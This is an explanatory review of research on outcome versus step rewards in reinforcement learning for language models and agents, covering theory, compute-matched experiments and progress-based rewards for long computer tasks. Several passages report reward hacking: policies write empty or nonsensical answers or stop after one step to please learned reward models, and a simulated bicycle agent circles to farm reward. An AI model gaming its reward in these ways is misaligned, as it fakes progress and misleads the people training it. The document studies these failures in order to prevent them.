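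During selection, the reward model scores solutions from the same model whose work was labelled. During training, the policy moves towards whatever the reward model rates highly, including kinds of solution that no one labelled. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent trained against a learned step reward kept raising that reward on validation tasks while its success rate peaked and then fell. Training several reward models on different parts of the data did not help, because all of their scores kept rising. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports cruder failures in mathematics. Some policies learned to write empty or nonsensical answers that scored highly, and others wrote a single step and stopped, probably because an answer with few steps has few chances to contain a bad one.

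Selection also depends only on which solution ranks highest, whereas training depends on the size of the score differences. Suppose one reward model gives a good and a bad solution 0.51 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Both select the good solution, but if the trainer only subtracts the mean, the advantages are ±0.01 with the first model and ±0.4 with the second. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports experiments in which a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would equalise the advantages in this example, but it would also magnify any noise in closely spaced scores.

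Uesato and colleagues used reward models both to select solutions and to supply rewards for training. The step-trained reward model was slightly better at selection, with a final-answer error of 14.1% against 14.8% for the outcome-trained one, but it was worse as a source of rewards. When each policy wrote only its single most likely solution, the error fell from 41.1% before reinforcement learning to 34.4% with the step-trained reward model and 31.2% with the outcome-trained one. The labels may not be responsible for this difference, because the step-trained model picked the best candidate at every step, while the outcome-trained one picked among complete solutions. Neither study matched the computing cost of the two kinds of supervision, as a later one did.

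### How success decays along a chain

GSM8K solutions are only a few steps long, but the theoretical case for step rewards concerns much longer tasks. It starts with the probability of completing a task of *H* steps, where *H* is called the horizon. If every step has to succeed, and each does so independently with probability *p*, that probability is *p<sup>H</sup>*. The last column below applies the formula for uniform groups to eight attempts.

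| Success per step | Steps | Success on the whole task | Groups of eight with no update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 36% | 3% |
| 90% | 20 | 12% | 35% |
| 95% | 50 | 7.7% | 53% |
| 90% | 50 | 0.5% | 96% |

An agent that gets nine in ten steps right would rarely complete a 50-step task without an error, so an outcome reward would give it almost nothing to learn from.

Real tasks can be harder or easier than this. In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained GSM8K problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two and 56.8% of chains of three, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%, so it apparently also had trouble carrying results from one problem to the next. But agents with tools can often notice and repair a mistake, as Zhu and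 colleagues' agents did, so one bad step need not ruin the task.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in adding up step scores. On 100-step tasks, an agent with 99% accuracy per step gets 99 steps right on average but completes only 37% of the tasks. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) calls this gap an objective mismatch and proposes starting with the sum of the step scores, which is easier to learn from, and gradually shifting to their product. In a sample of 50 solutions to GSM8K problems, 16% had at least 80% of their steps right and still gave a wrong answer.

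### When a total score is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under a standard assumption about the data, learning from outcomes does not take exponentially more data as tasks get longer.

They start from a fixed set of *n* trajectories collected by an old policy. Each step has a reward, but the learner sees only the total for each trajectory. The learner searches a set of candidate reward functions, 𝓡, for the one whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals. It can then fill in the missing step rewards and run any algorithm that needs them. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the resulting estimate of a new policy's value is off by at most

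$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *J*(*π*) is the policy's true expected total, the version with *r̂* is the estimate, and the symbol ≲ hides a constant factor. To keep the error bound fixed, *n* has to grow with the cube of the horizon, so doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many trajectories. Because this growth is polynomial rather than exponential, outcome supervision is no harder than step supervision "up to polynomial factors".

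Total scores from several attempts can reveal which individual steps were correct. Suppose the task is to enter a code of 20 binary digits, and the score is the number of correct digits. One score does not show which digits were right, but 20 suitably varied attempts give 20 equations in 20 unknowns, and solving them reveals the code.

The coverage coefficient, *C*, expresses the assumption about the data. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy would take an action in a situation to how often the old policy did. The old data must therefore include every action the new policy would take, and not too rarely, but these actions may be scattered over different trajectories. If the old policy entered digits at random, each correct digit appears in half of its attempts, so *C* is 2. The complete code appears in only one attempt in 1,048,576, but the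 theorem doesn't require it to appear at all.

If the score is 1 when all 20 digits are right and 0 otherwise, the reward for the last digit depends on all the earlier ones, so the description of the situation has to record whether they were right. Random attempts almost never reach the last digit with everything correct so far, and *C* rises to about a million. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is of little use. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) proves a matching lower limit for learners that generate their own attempts and see only the final reward. Each failure rules out at most one code, whereas a score for each digit would reveal the code after one attempt. With only the final reward, the expected success rate on a 20-digit code can still be at least 0.90 below the best possible after 100,000 attempts.

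Language agents are closer to the all-or-nothing version. An agent's situation at any turn is the whole history so far, so once two trajectories differ, they never share a situation again, and covering every situation means covering whole trajectories. Agents do better than random guessing because a pretrained model already succeeds some of the time. If a new policy produces only the old policy's successful trajectories, in the same proportions, *C* is 1 divided by the old success rate. That is 2.8 for 20 steps with a 95% success rate per step, and 194 for 50 steps at 90%.

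### How far back an outcome reaches

Emadi asks more narrowly how many final outcomes it takes to tell whether one particular early step was sound. Later steps make those outcomes less reliable evidence, because they can introduce new errors or repair an earlier flaw.

The amount of blurring is expressed by a number *η* between 0 and 1, the share of the statistical difference between "this step was good" and "this step was bad" that survives each later step. Suppose the work is either sound or flawed, and every later step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other. Then *η* = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. With a 50% chance of switching, *η* is 0 and a single step erases the evidence. If *k* steps separate the step in question from the outcome, telling good from bad with a total error probability of at most *ε* takes at least

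$$n \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{k}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes, where *Δ*² measures how different the two cases are immediately after the step. The number of outcomes needed thus grows exponentially with distance. Turning the formula round gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance at which *n* outcomes can suffice, which is roughly ln(*nΔ*²)/ln(1/*η*). With a million outcomes and *Δ*² = 0.1, it is about 110 steps if *η* is 0.9, but only 32 if *η* is 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes adds just 6.6 steps in the first case.

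Emadi's result is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem. Emadi points out that when every step can fail, coverage gets exponentially worse as the process gets longer, so the theorem's guarantee stops being polynomial. The tasks also differ. Jia and colleagues estimate how good a whole policy is, using the recorded steps as well as the totals, whereas Emadi's limit applies to judging one step from final outcomes alone.

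This limit is less severe for training than it sounds. If outcomes barely reveal whether a step was good, that step barely changes the current agent's success rate, so misjudging it does little immediate harm. The step can matter a great deal later, as the agent improves. In a 50-step chain with 90% success per step, getting the first step right raises the chance of success only from 0 to 0.6%. For an agent that had mastered the other 49 steps, it would raise the chance from 0 to 100%.

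Emadi's analysis also suggests that step labels need not cover every step. A check partway through reduces the number of steps that evidence must pass through, and even spacing is best when every step weakens the evidence equally. For a 50-step process with *η* = 0.85, *Δ*² = 0.2 and 10,000 outcomes, the critical horizon is 47 steps, so a single check at the midpoint puts every step within that distance of either the check or the final outcome.

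### What step rewards and curricula change

Motwani and colleagues analysed how rare success affects the training update. Let *s* be the chance that the whole chain succeeds. Improving one step raises *s* in proportion to *s*, so the square of the average update is proportional to *s*². When *s* is small, the variance of an update averaged over *N* attempts is proportional to *s*/*N*. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared average divided by the variance, is therefore proportional to *N* × *s*, the expected number of successes. To expect ten successes, a trainer needs 28 attempts at the 20-step task with 95% success per step, but about 1,940 at the 50-step task with 90%.

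More attempts reduce the noise but leave the average update tiny, because in the model it also shrinks exponentially with chain length. A curriculum avoids both problems by training on short chains first and adding a step only when the agent has nearly mastered the previous ones. For example, to succeed on half of all 50-step chains, the agent has to cut its error rate to about 1.4% per step before moving on. It then usually reaches the newest step, so the number of attempts needed per update grows only in proportion to chain length.

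Step rewards have much the same effect in this model. If the agent earns a reward for each step it completes before its first mistake, it learns from reaching step 10 even when it fails at step 11. It learns the early steps first, then later ones as the early steps become reliable, and the number of attempts it needs again grows in proportion to length. The analysis assumes that the step labels are correct and that separate parameters control the skill needed at each step.

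The experiments tested only the curriculum. Every version of the model trained with outcome rewards alone, and the table shows each version's accuracy on chains of one to five problems.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
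| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Lengths one to five in order | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Without step labels, the curriculum nearly tripled accuracy on chains of four and five. Training only on chains of five lowered accuracy on those chains, as one might expect when few attempts earn a reward.

In long tasks, the reward arrives late and few sequences of actions earn it. *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separated these two easily confused features in a model simple enough to solve exactly. An agent makes a series of moves towards a target and earns most of its reward for finishing close to it. Learning time grew exponentially with the number of dimensions of the space and with the square of the agent's initial distance from the target, but it did not grow with the number of moves. The delay added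 only a later phase in which an agent that could already hit the target straightened its path to save effort.

This fits the chain example better than it first appears to. In the pursuit model, the final position is the sum of all the moves, so a later move can make up for a bad one, whereas each added step in a chain is another chance to lose the whole reward. A longer chain therefore makes success rarer as well as later, and the exponential decay comes from the rarity, not the delay.

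The pursuit model also leaves out sampling noise, because it follows the average update, as if the agent had unlimited attempts. Assigning credit over many turns is hard largely because of that noise. The agent's actions also don't affect the target, and each time step has its own parameters, unlike in a language model. The result shows that delay alone need not slow learning exponentially, but it doesn't show that delay is harmless for agents with a limited number of attempts.

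### Where the results disagree

Most of these results are consistent once their assumptions are clear, but some of the conclusions drawn from them conflict. Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed advantage of step supervision probably comes from imperfect algorithms, whereas Emadi describes the barrier as structural. Each claim is right where its assumption holds, but neither can be true of all tasks.

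Some of the same researchers later showed that length is not the only source of difficulty. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to agents that collect their own data. The number of attempts needed again grows as the cube of the horizon when good coverage is possible. But the paper also constructs a two-step task on which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters when the agent learns from the total reward, and only with the square of that number when it learns from step rewards. That task must break one of the conditions of the positive result.

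Jia and colleagues' theorem allows outcome and step supervision to differ by a polynomial factor. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), derives a gap that grows as *n*/log *n*, where *n* is here the number of reasoning steps. Ignoring constants and using natural logarithms, that is a factor of about 6.7 at 20 steps, large enough for a developer to notice the cost of the extra attempts.

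Theory and experiment clash most clearly over mixing easy and hard tasks. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified one-layer model that has to follow a path through a graph. They prove that rewarding only the final answer teaches the model to follow the path step by step if the training data include enough short examples, and that learning becomes infeasible as those examples disappear. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for another small model. If difficulty rises smoothly, the easier problems become learnable first and help make the next ones learnable, without anyone arranging the order. Large gaps in difficulty cause long plateaus. They saw the same pattern when training models to multiply numbers of different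 lengths.

Yet when Motwani and colleagues trained a model on a mix of chains of one to five problems, its performance fell sharply. This may partly be because the proofs describe simplified models with enough time to learn, while the experiment gave a real model a fixed training budget. The steps in difficulty may also have been too large, since the untrained model's accuracy more than halved from single problems to chains of two. But a shortage of successes can't fully explain the drop. The untrained model already solved a third of the two-problem chains, which is plenty to learn from, and after mixed training it solved only an eighth.

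## A test of step rewards at equal computing cost

The theory of credit assignment deals with how many attempts a learner needs, but not with how much computation the step scores require. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) included that computation in their comparison in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They trained six small language models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They used 1,668 runs because they expected effects about as large as the chance variation between runs, and they preregistered the hypotheses and main comparisons for each study. Their step reward did slightly better than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but much worse on the same computing budget.

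### Scoring a step by sampling continuations

This step reward needs no human labels. The trainer cuts each solution into six segments at five fixed positions, and the model writes several continuations from each cut. A program checks their final answers. The share of correct answers estimates the value of the partial solution, meaning the probability that the current model will reach the right answer from there. Each segment's credit is the value at its end minus the value at its start. The researchers call this a Monte-Carlo reward because it uses estimates from random samples.

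Suppose a solution begins well, slips in its fifth segment and ends with a wrong answer. Half of its group got the answer right, so after division by the standard deviation its outcome advantage is −1. The trainer assumes a value of 0.5 at the start of every problem. With four continuations per cut, the numbers might be:

| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct continuations from its end | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | none needed |
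| Value at its end | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Credit | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Credit plus outcome advantage | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −1.75 | −1.25 |

The segment with the mistake gets the largest penalty. But the trainer adds the credit to the outcome advantage instead of replacing it, so the four sound segments still have negative advantages. Even segments 2 and 3, which improved the odds of success, are penalized, though less heavily.

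A simple calculation shows why this is expensive. If all solutions are equally long and the *m* cuts are evenly spaced, one continuation from every cut adds up to *m*/2 solution lengths. With *k* continuations per cut, their share of all generated tokens is

$$\frac{km}{km+2}$$

For five cuts and four continuations, the formula gives 20/22, or 91%, which matches the share Singh and colleagues measured. For one and two continuations, it gives 71% and 83%, and they measured 70% and 83%.

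### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, the harder problems in the MATH dataset and a limit of 380 tokens per solution. Each method could generate 12.25 million tokens, including the continuations. This was enough for 584 updates with outcome-only GRPO but only 50 with the Monte-Carlo reward.

After the same number of updates, the Monte-Carlo reward led by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 2.1). At equal tokens it was 14.3 points behind (12.7 to 16.0), and at equal GPU time it was 7.8 points behind (6.8 to 8.8). Only the equal-token comparison was a preregistered main test. The other two were exploratory, but the deficit at equal GPU time appeared in all 12 pairs of runs.

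Comparing the methods by time gives a different result from comparing them by tokens, because some tokens take longer to process than others. An update with four continuations per cut used 12 times as many tokens as an outcome-only update but took less than four times as long, about 9.8 seconds against 2.6. Continuations take less time per token because a GPU can generate them in large batches and the trainer discards them after scoring. Outcome-only GRPO, by contrast, spends 61% of its time updating the model's weights. Counting only tokens therefore overstates the disadvantage of the Monte-Carlo reward for a developer who pays by the hour.

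Singh and colleagues then repeated the test with 12 new random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) and fewer continuations. The last three columns show the difference from outcome-only GRPO in percentage points, with 95% intervals where available. The model started at about 22% accuracy.

| Continuations per cut | Updates | GPU hours | Accuracy at equal tokens (%) | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal time |
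|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 599 | 0.43 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 163 | 0.20 | 34.3 | +1.4 | −6.8 (−7.6 to −6.0) | −2.2 (−2.8 to −1.7) |
| 2 | 92 | 0.16 | 29.9 | +1.8 | −11.2 (−12.4 to −10.1) | −5.1 (−6.2 to −4.0) |
| 4 | 50 | 0.14 | 26.3 | +1.0 | −14.9 (−15.8 to −14.0) | −7.8 (−8.8 to −6.8) |

One continuation per cut was about as useful per update as four and took far less computing, even though a single continuation can only estimate a value as 0 or 1. Singh and colleagues calculate that with four continuations, the randomness in sampling them accounts for only about 4% of the update's average squared size. By contrast, *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) argues that when credit is assigned to single tokens, using too few continuations early in a solution often gives the credit the wrong sign, which can make it worse than an outcome reward. The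 difference may come from the newer study's coarser segments and from the outcome advantage that remains in every segment's total.

The short solution limit probably exaggerates the deficits. At the start, the model hit the limit in about three-quarters of its solutions, so part of what every run learned was to finish within it. By the end of the token budget, that share had fallen to 22% with outcome-only GRPO but only to 67% with four continuations. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens fell from 14.3 points to 6.6.

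The comparison at equal time also stopped early, when the faster run had used up its tokens. A further preregistered study, with the 768-token limit, gave every method as much time as outcome-only GRPO needed to use up its budget. The reward with four continuations finished 3.3 points behind outcome-only GRPO (2.4 to 4.3). With one continuation, the estimate was 1.1 points behind, but the interval ran from 2.8 behind to 0.5 ahead, which is too uncertain to call a loss. The estimate is also far from 14.3 points.

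### Why a good direction was not enough

Developers can test a step reward before starting a training run. They compute the parameter update it produces on a fixed batch of solutions and compare that update with the gradient of expected accuracy, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises expected accuracy fastest. Singh and colleagues estimated that gradient from separate samples and tried two such tests.

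The alignment test looks only at what step credit adds. An outcome reward can produce any update that gives each whole solution a single weight. Let *d* be the step reward's update, *d<sub>V</sub>* the closest update of that whole-solution kind, and *h* the gradient. For a very small step, the benefit of *d* over *d<sub>V</sub>* is

$$h \cdot (d - d_V) = h_\perp \cdot d_\perp$$

where ⊥ marks the part of each that no weighting of whole solutions can produce. The test measures the cosine between these two parts, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The Monte-Carlo reward averaged 0.84 over four measurements. When the researchers shuffled its credits within each solution, the cosine dropped to about zero.

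Training did not confirm this. In a separate study with 32 updates and a learning rate ten times higher, outcome-only GRPO improved accuracy by 5.6 points. Adding the Monte-Carlo credit with a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 gave results within 3 points of outcome-only GRPO. With a weight of 5, accuracy ended 12.4 points (8.7 to 16.1) lower than with outcome-only GRPO.

The credit still pointed in the right direction in two high-weight runs that the researchers checked during training. The cosine never fell below 0.969, even as accuracy in one of the runs fell from 25% to 12%. A cosine describes the direction of a small step from the current parameters, not how far training can safely go in that direction. The randomness of the model's word choices (its entropy) more than doubled, and the model moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as it did with a low weight. Singh and colleagues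 consider this consistent with optimizing an imperfect reward too hard, but they did not isolate the cause. The run with weight 5 also scaled the credit differently from the low-weight runs. At weight 4, with the same scaling, the accuracy loss was 10.5 points, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

The other test also accounts for noise and cost. For an update *u* and an estimated gradient *ĥ*, its efficiency is

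$$\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\,[u \cdot \hat h]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|u\|^2}$$

An update scores well if it reliably points towards higher accuracy and badly if most of its size is noise. Relative to outcome-only GRPO, the reward with four continuations scored 1.56 per update but only 0.145 per generated token. Training later confirmed the per-token ranking of one, two and four continuations.

The test was less accurate at predicting the size of accuracy changes. The researchers assumed that a reward with half the efficiency per token would need twice the tokens to reach a given accuracy. Averaged over training, predictions based on this assumption overestimated the accuracy of each of the five rewards they checked by 0.8 to 1.8 points. Errors of that size matter little when a reward does 15 points worse, but they can completely hide a potential gain of one point.

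### Step scores without continuations

Two of those five rewards came from a critic, a small statistical model that predicts the value of a partial solution from the language model's internal state. A critic needs no continuations, so these two rewards test whether step credit helps when most of the extra computation is removed. At equal tokens, crediting each segment with the change in predicted value made no clear difference (−0.4 points, interval −1.2 to +0.3). Subtracting the predicted value from the final reward gave a lead of 0.7 points, but only at the last evaluation. Running and fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal time the two versions scored 1.2 and 0.7 points lower.

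The critic's predictions were much less accurate than the Monte-Carlo estimates, so this result does not rule out gains from more accurate step scores that take little compute. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge mathematical steps did far worse when Singh and colleagues used its scores as the reward in a small pilot. The policy stopped marking its final answers in the required way, and its accuracy fell to 4.3%. Adding the outcome reward did not prevent this.

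A more cautious design may avoid this. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used learned step scores only when every solution in a group was wrong, and ordinary GRPO otherwise. Of the scorers it compared, only the one it introduces substantially improved average accuracy over GRPO. Training with that scorer beat training with a standard one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, by 2.1 points. The quality of the scores evidently matters a great deal, and the Monte-Carlo results do not show what a good learned scorer would add.

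### Choosing problems of middling difficulty

Compute can also go into choosing training problems. In the version that Singh and colleagues tested, a critic predicts before each update how often the model will solve each of 24 candidate problems. The trainer keeps the six with predicted solve rates closest to 50%, plus two others at random. The critic makes its predictions in one pass through the problem statements, without generating any tokens.

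With equal token use, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B (1.2 to 2.1) and by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.4 to 1.1). With equal time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Both results recurred on new seeds and on 1,543 test problems that no earlier study had used. Picking eight of the same candidates at random did not reproduce these results. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems.

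Selecting problems with predicted success rates near 50% raised the share of informative groups in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some. The usual argument for this method, that it produces fewer uniform groups, therefore can't be the whole explanation. The average difficulty of the candidates better predicted whether selection would help. Selection helped significantly in four of the five settings where the predicted success rate averaged below 50%, and in none of the seven where it was higher. When most candidates are too hard, choosing those near 50% means training on easier problems.

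The researchers tested this by changing the target success rate. Choosing problems with a predicted success rate of 25% removed the gain on both models. On Qwen3-0.6B, a target of 85% kept a gain of 2.4 points, although it produced informative groups hardly more often than ordinary training did. The pattern resembles the benefit Motwani and colleagues got from starting with short chains. It may not hold everywhere. In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), targets of 30% and 70% both did worse than 50% on a number puzzle called Countdown.

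How the trainer finds suitable problems also affects how much computation training uses. *DAPO* generates whole groups of solutions and discards those in which every solution scores the same. This lost 1.8 points at an equal token budget, because the discarded solutions count towards it. Choosing problems using a simple record of how often the model had recently solved each one gained 0.6 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, without a critic.

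Even the successful version mostly provides a head start. It reached outcome-only GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens, but its 1.9-point lead on Qwen3-0.6B shrank to a statistically uncertain 0.5 points when training ran twice as long. Doubling outcome-only GRPO's learning rate on that model improved accuracy as much as selecting problems did. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, doubling the initial learning rate and then lowering it during training brought outcome-only GRPO to within half a point of problem selection. A developer who has not tuned the learning rate should probably try that first.

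### How far the result reaches

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported the opposite result for much the same kind of step credit in *VinePPO*. They sampled nine continuations from every reasoning step and used the changes in value as advantages. Their method reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, and it beat GRPO when both trained on the same number of solutions. Increasing the continuations from one to three to nine made training faster overall, even though each update took longer.

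Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The reported time savings are relative to PPO, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's second network was barely better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Comparing methods on the same number of solutions also leaves out the tokens spent on continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues also used models already fine-tuned on the task and cut solutions at the natural boundaries between steps. Singh and colleagues tested an adaptation rather than a reproduction, with four continuations at fixed positions. It trailed outcome-only GRPO by 1.1 points at equal time.

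Reusing the continuations for training might recover some of the computing time spent on them. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a method that arranges continuations in a tree and trains on the branches as well. In the newer study, a simplified version was 5.2 points behind at equal time because each update took 45 seconds instead of 6. That version used two continuations per cut and one level of branching, while the original uses six continuations and three levels, so the original design remains untested at equal time.

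All these comparisons of computing cost used small models, solutions of at most 768 tokens, and numerical answers that a program could check. Every test of step rewards at equal computing cost used Qwen models. The results at equal time could change on different hardware, since they depend on how quickly a GPU generates text relative to how quickly it trains the model.

The same method would require more computing for agents. With evenly spaced cuts after each of the first 79 turns of an 80-turn attempt, a single continuation per cut would account for about 98% of the generated tokens. Restarting a written solution requires only giving the model the text so far, but restarting a coding agent also requires restoring its files and processes to their state at the cut.

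Outcome rewards are also weakest on long tasks, so a compute-intensive step reward has more room to help there. The evidence is limited and not encouraging. Singh and colleagues trained on a selection of problems so hard that 89% of groups were uniform. Over three seeds, outcome-only GRPO gained 2.6 points on average, while the version with Monte-Carlo credit lost 1.7. If the model almost never solves a problem, its continuations will almost all fail too, and they provide little information about which steps were good. Step rewards that the trainer reads directly from the environment require no continuations and don't depend on the model eventually solving the problem.

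## Rewarding measured progress on long computer tasks

On some computer tasks, a program can supply step rewards by inspecting the files the agent has produced so far and measuring how much of the work is done. The program needs a record of what correct files look like at each stage, which most tasks don't include. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by starting from the answer and working backward to the task.

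They built 1,170 tasks this way in seven fields, including data engineering, computer security and quantum computing, and trained open models on them. The tasks are long for training material. Gemini 3.6 Flash spent a median of 12.4 minutes per attempt, compared with 0.5 to 2.0 minutes for five earlier collections.

### Building a task backward

A generator program first creates what Hu and colleagues call a latent world, the complete and correct state of a dataset. For a retail warehouse, this is the full list of customers, products and transactions. The program also defines the stages of the work and how they depend on each other. It then writes the data to ordinary files and damages them, for instance by duplicating some records and deleting others, while keeping track of the damage. The agent gets the damaged files and a description of what to produce, which for the warehouse is a clean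 database and two reports.

The program generated the original data and every defect, so it has the right answer without solving the task. The damage is also reversible, so an agent can work out the answer from the material it is given. In an accounting task made by the same method, a fictitious company holds $246 million in cash. Its annual report lists $239 million, an amendment $243 million, a quarterly report $230 million, and the latest entry in a structured data feed $246 million. A policy document specifies which source takes precedence, and following it gives $246 million.

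The same hidden data can grade half-finished work. Each task has a list of checkpoints, with a median of eight. The warehouse task has nine, covering matters such as the database structure, the main tables, the links between tables and the final summary. After every turn, a scorer compares the agent's files with the latent world and gives each checkpoint *v* a score *c<sub>v</sub>* between 0 and 1. A checkpoint then counts only as much as the weakest thing it depends on. Total progress, written Φ and called the potential, is

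$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{v} w_v \min_{u \,\in\, \{v\} \,\cup\, \mathrm{pre}(v)} c_u(s)$$

where *s* is the state of the files, the weights *w<sub>v</sub>* add up to 1, and pre(*v*) contains all direct and indirect prerequisites of *v*. Suppose the links between tables have a weight of 0.1 and look perfect, but one of the linked tables scores only 0.4. The links then add 0.04 to the total instead of 0.1. A correct-looking summary built on a wrong table earns nothing.

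Hu and colleagues admit a task only if its scorer passes several checks. Fourteen known tricks, such as submitting empty files or copying the input, must all score 0. The progress score must rise along a reference solution, fall when the agent destroys finished work, and reach 1 exactly when a separate pass-or-fail check accepts the result. The scorer shares no code with that check, so a bug in one does not carry over to the other. These checks rule out only the tricks that someone thought of, so an agent could still exploit the scorer in other ways.

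Once a generator exists, creating a new task takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time, and neither a person nor a language model has to score any steps. Most of the work is in writing the generators. Coding agents wrote them, and the researchers reviewed them. The method needs tasks whose answer a program can create in advance. Hu and colleagues left out open-ended requests to improve something and tasks that rely on live services.

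### From progress to reward

The step reward for a turn is the change in progress during that turn, multiplied by 0.25. Let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the untouched files, with Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) = 0, and *s<sub>T</sub>* the files after the last turn. When the changes are added up, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = \Phi(s_T)$$

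Sums that collapse like this are called telescoping. The total reward for an attempt is therefore

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

where the first term is 1 if the agent submits its work and passes the check, and 0 otherwise. An agent that finishes everything but runs out of room before submitting gets 0.25.

The trainer credits each turn with all the reward from that turn onwards, then subtracts the group's average at the same turn number. The table shows an invented attempt at the warehouse task that ends without passing, but its progress values are levels that Hu and colleagues observed in real attempts. The last column shows the credit before the trainer subtracts the average.

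| Turn | Action | Progress afterwards | Change | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sets up part of the database structure | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.195 |
| 2 | loads part of every table | 0.26 | +0.21 | 0.183 |
| 3 | completes the structure and main tables | 0.69 | +0.43 | 0.130 |
| 4 | overwrites a good table with a bad one | 0.26 | −0.43 | 0.023 |
| 5 | restores the table | 0.69 | +0.43 | 0.130 |
| 6 | completes another checkpoint | 0.78 | +0.09 | 0.023 |

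Turn 4 did damage and turn 6 did useful work, yet both get a credit of 0.023. The credit depends only on progress before the turn and at the end of the attempt, which was 0.69 and 0.78 in both cases. The later repair therefore cancels the penalty for turn 4.

This follows from the formula. The credit for turn *t* equals the attempt's total reward minus 0.25 × Φ(*s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>), a term that was fixed before the agent chose its action. That term therefore acts as a baseline, and on average the agent learns the same thing as it would from a single final score equal to success plus a quarter of final progress. Grading after every turn can make the updates less noisy, but the final workspace determines what the agent learns to aim for.

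The reward also includes no process cost. A failed call that leaves the files untouched has a change of 0, but it still shares in the credit for later changes. An agent that needs 60 calls gets the same reward as one that needs 20, as long as it stays within the limits of 64 calls and 65,536 tokens.

### Shaping that changes the goal

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an early failure from 1998. The researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius and collected the reward on every lap.

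Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general remedy. A designer assigns each state a potential Φ and pays only for differences. With a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, a move from *s* to *s*′ earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Riding in a circle then gains nothing. If three moves forward earn 3 points each, the move back to the start loses 9. More generally, the extra rewards lower the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the ranking of the actions and the best policy don't change.

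That guarantee can fail when attempts end in states with different potentials. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, finds that shaping changes the total reward over an attempt of *N* steps by γ<sup>*N*</sup>Φ(*s<sub>N</sub>*) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>). The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, but the final one depends on its actions. In his example, one end state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the shaped rewards for entering them are 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to prefer the second. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops restores the guarantee.

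Hu and colleagues deliberately do not set the final potential to zero. If they did, the last step would cancel all the progress reward, and the failed attempts in a group would again all receive the same reward. Keeping the final potential provides a training signal from such a group, but it changes the objective.

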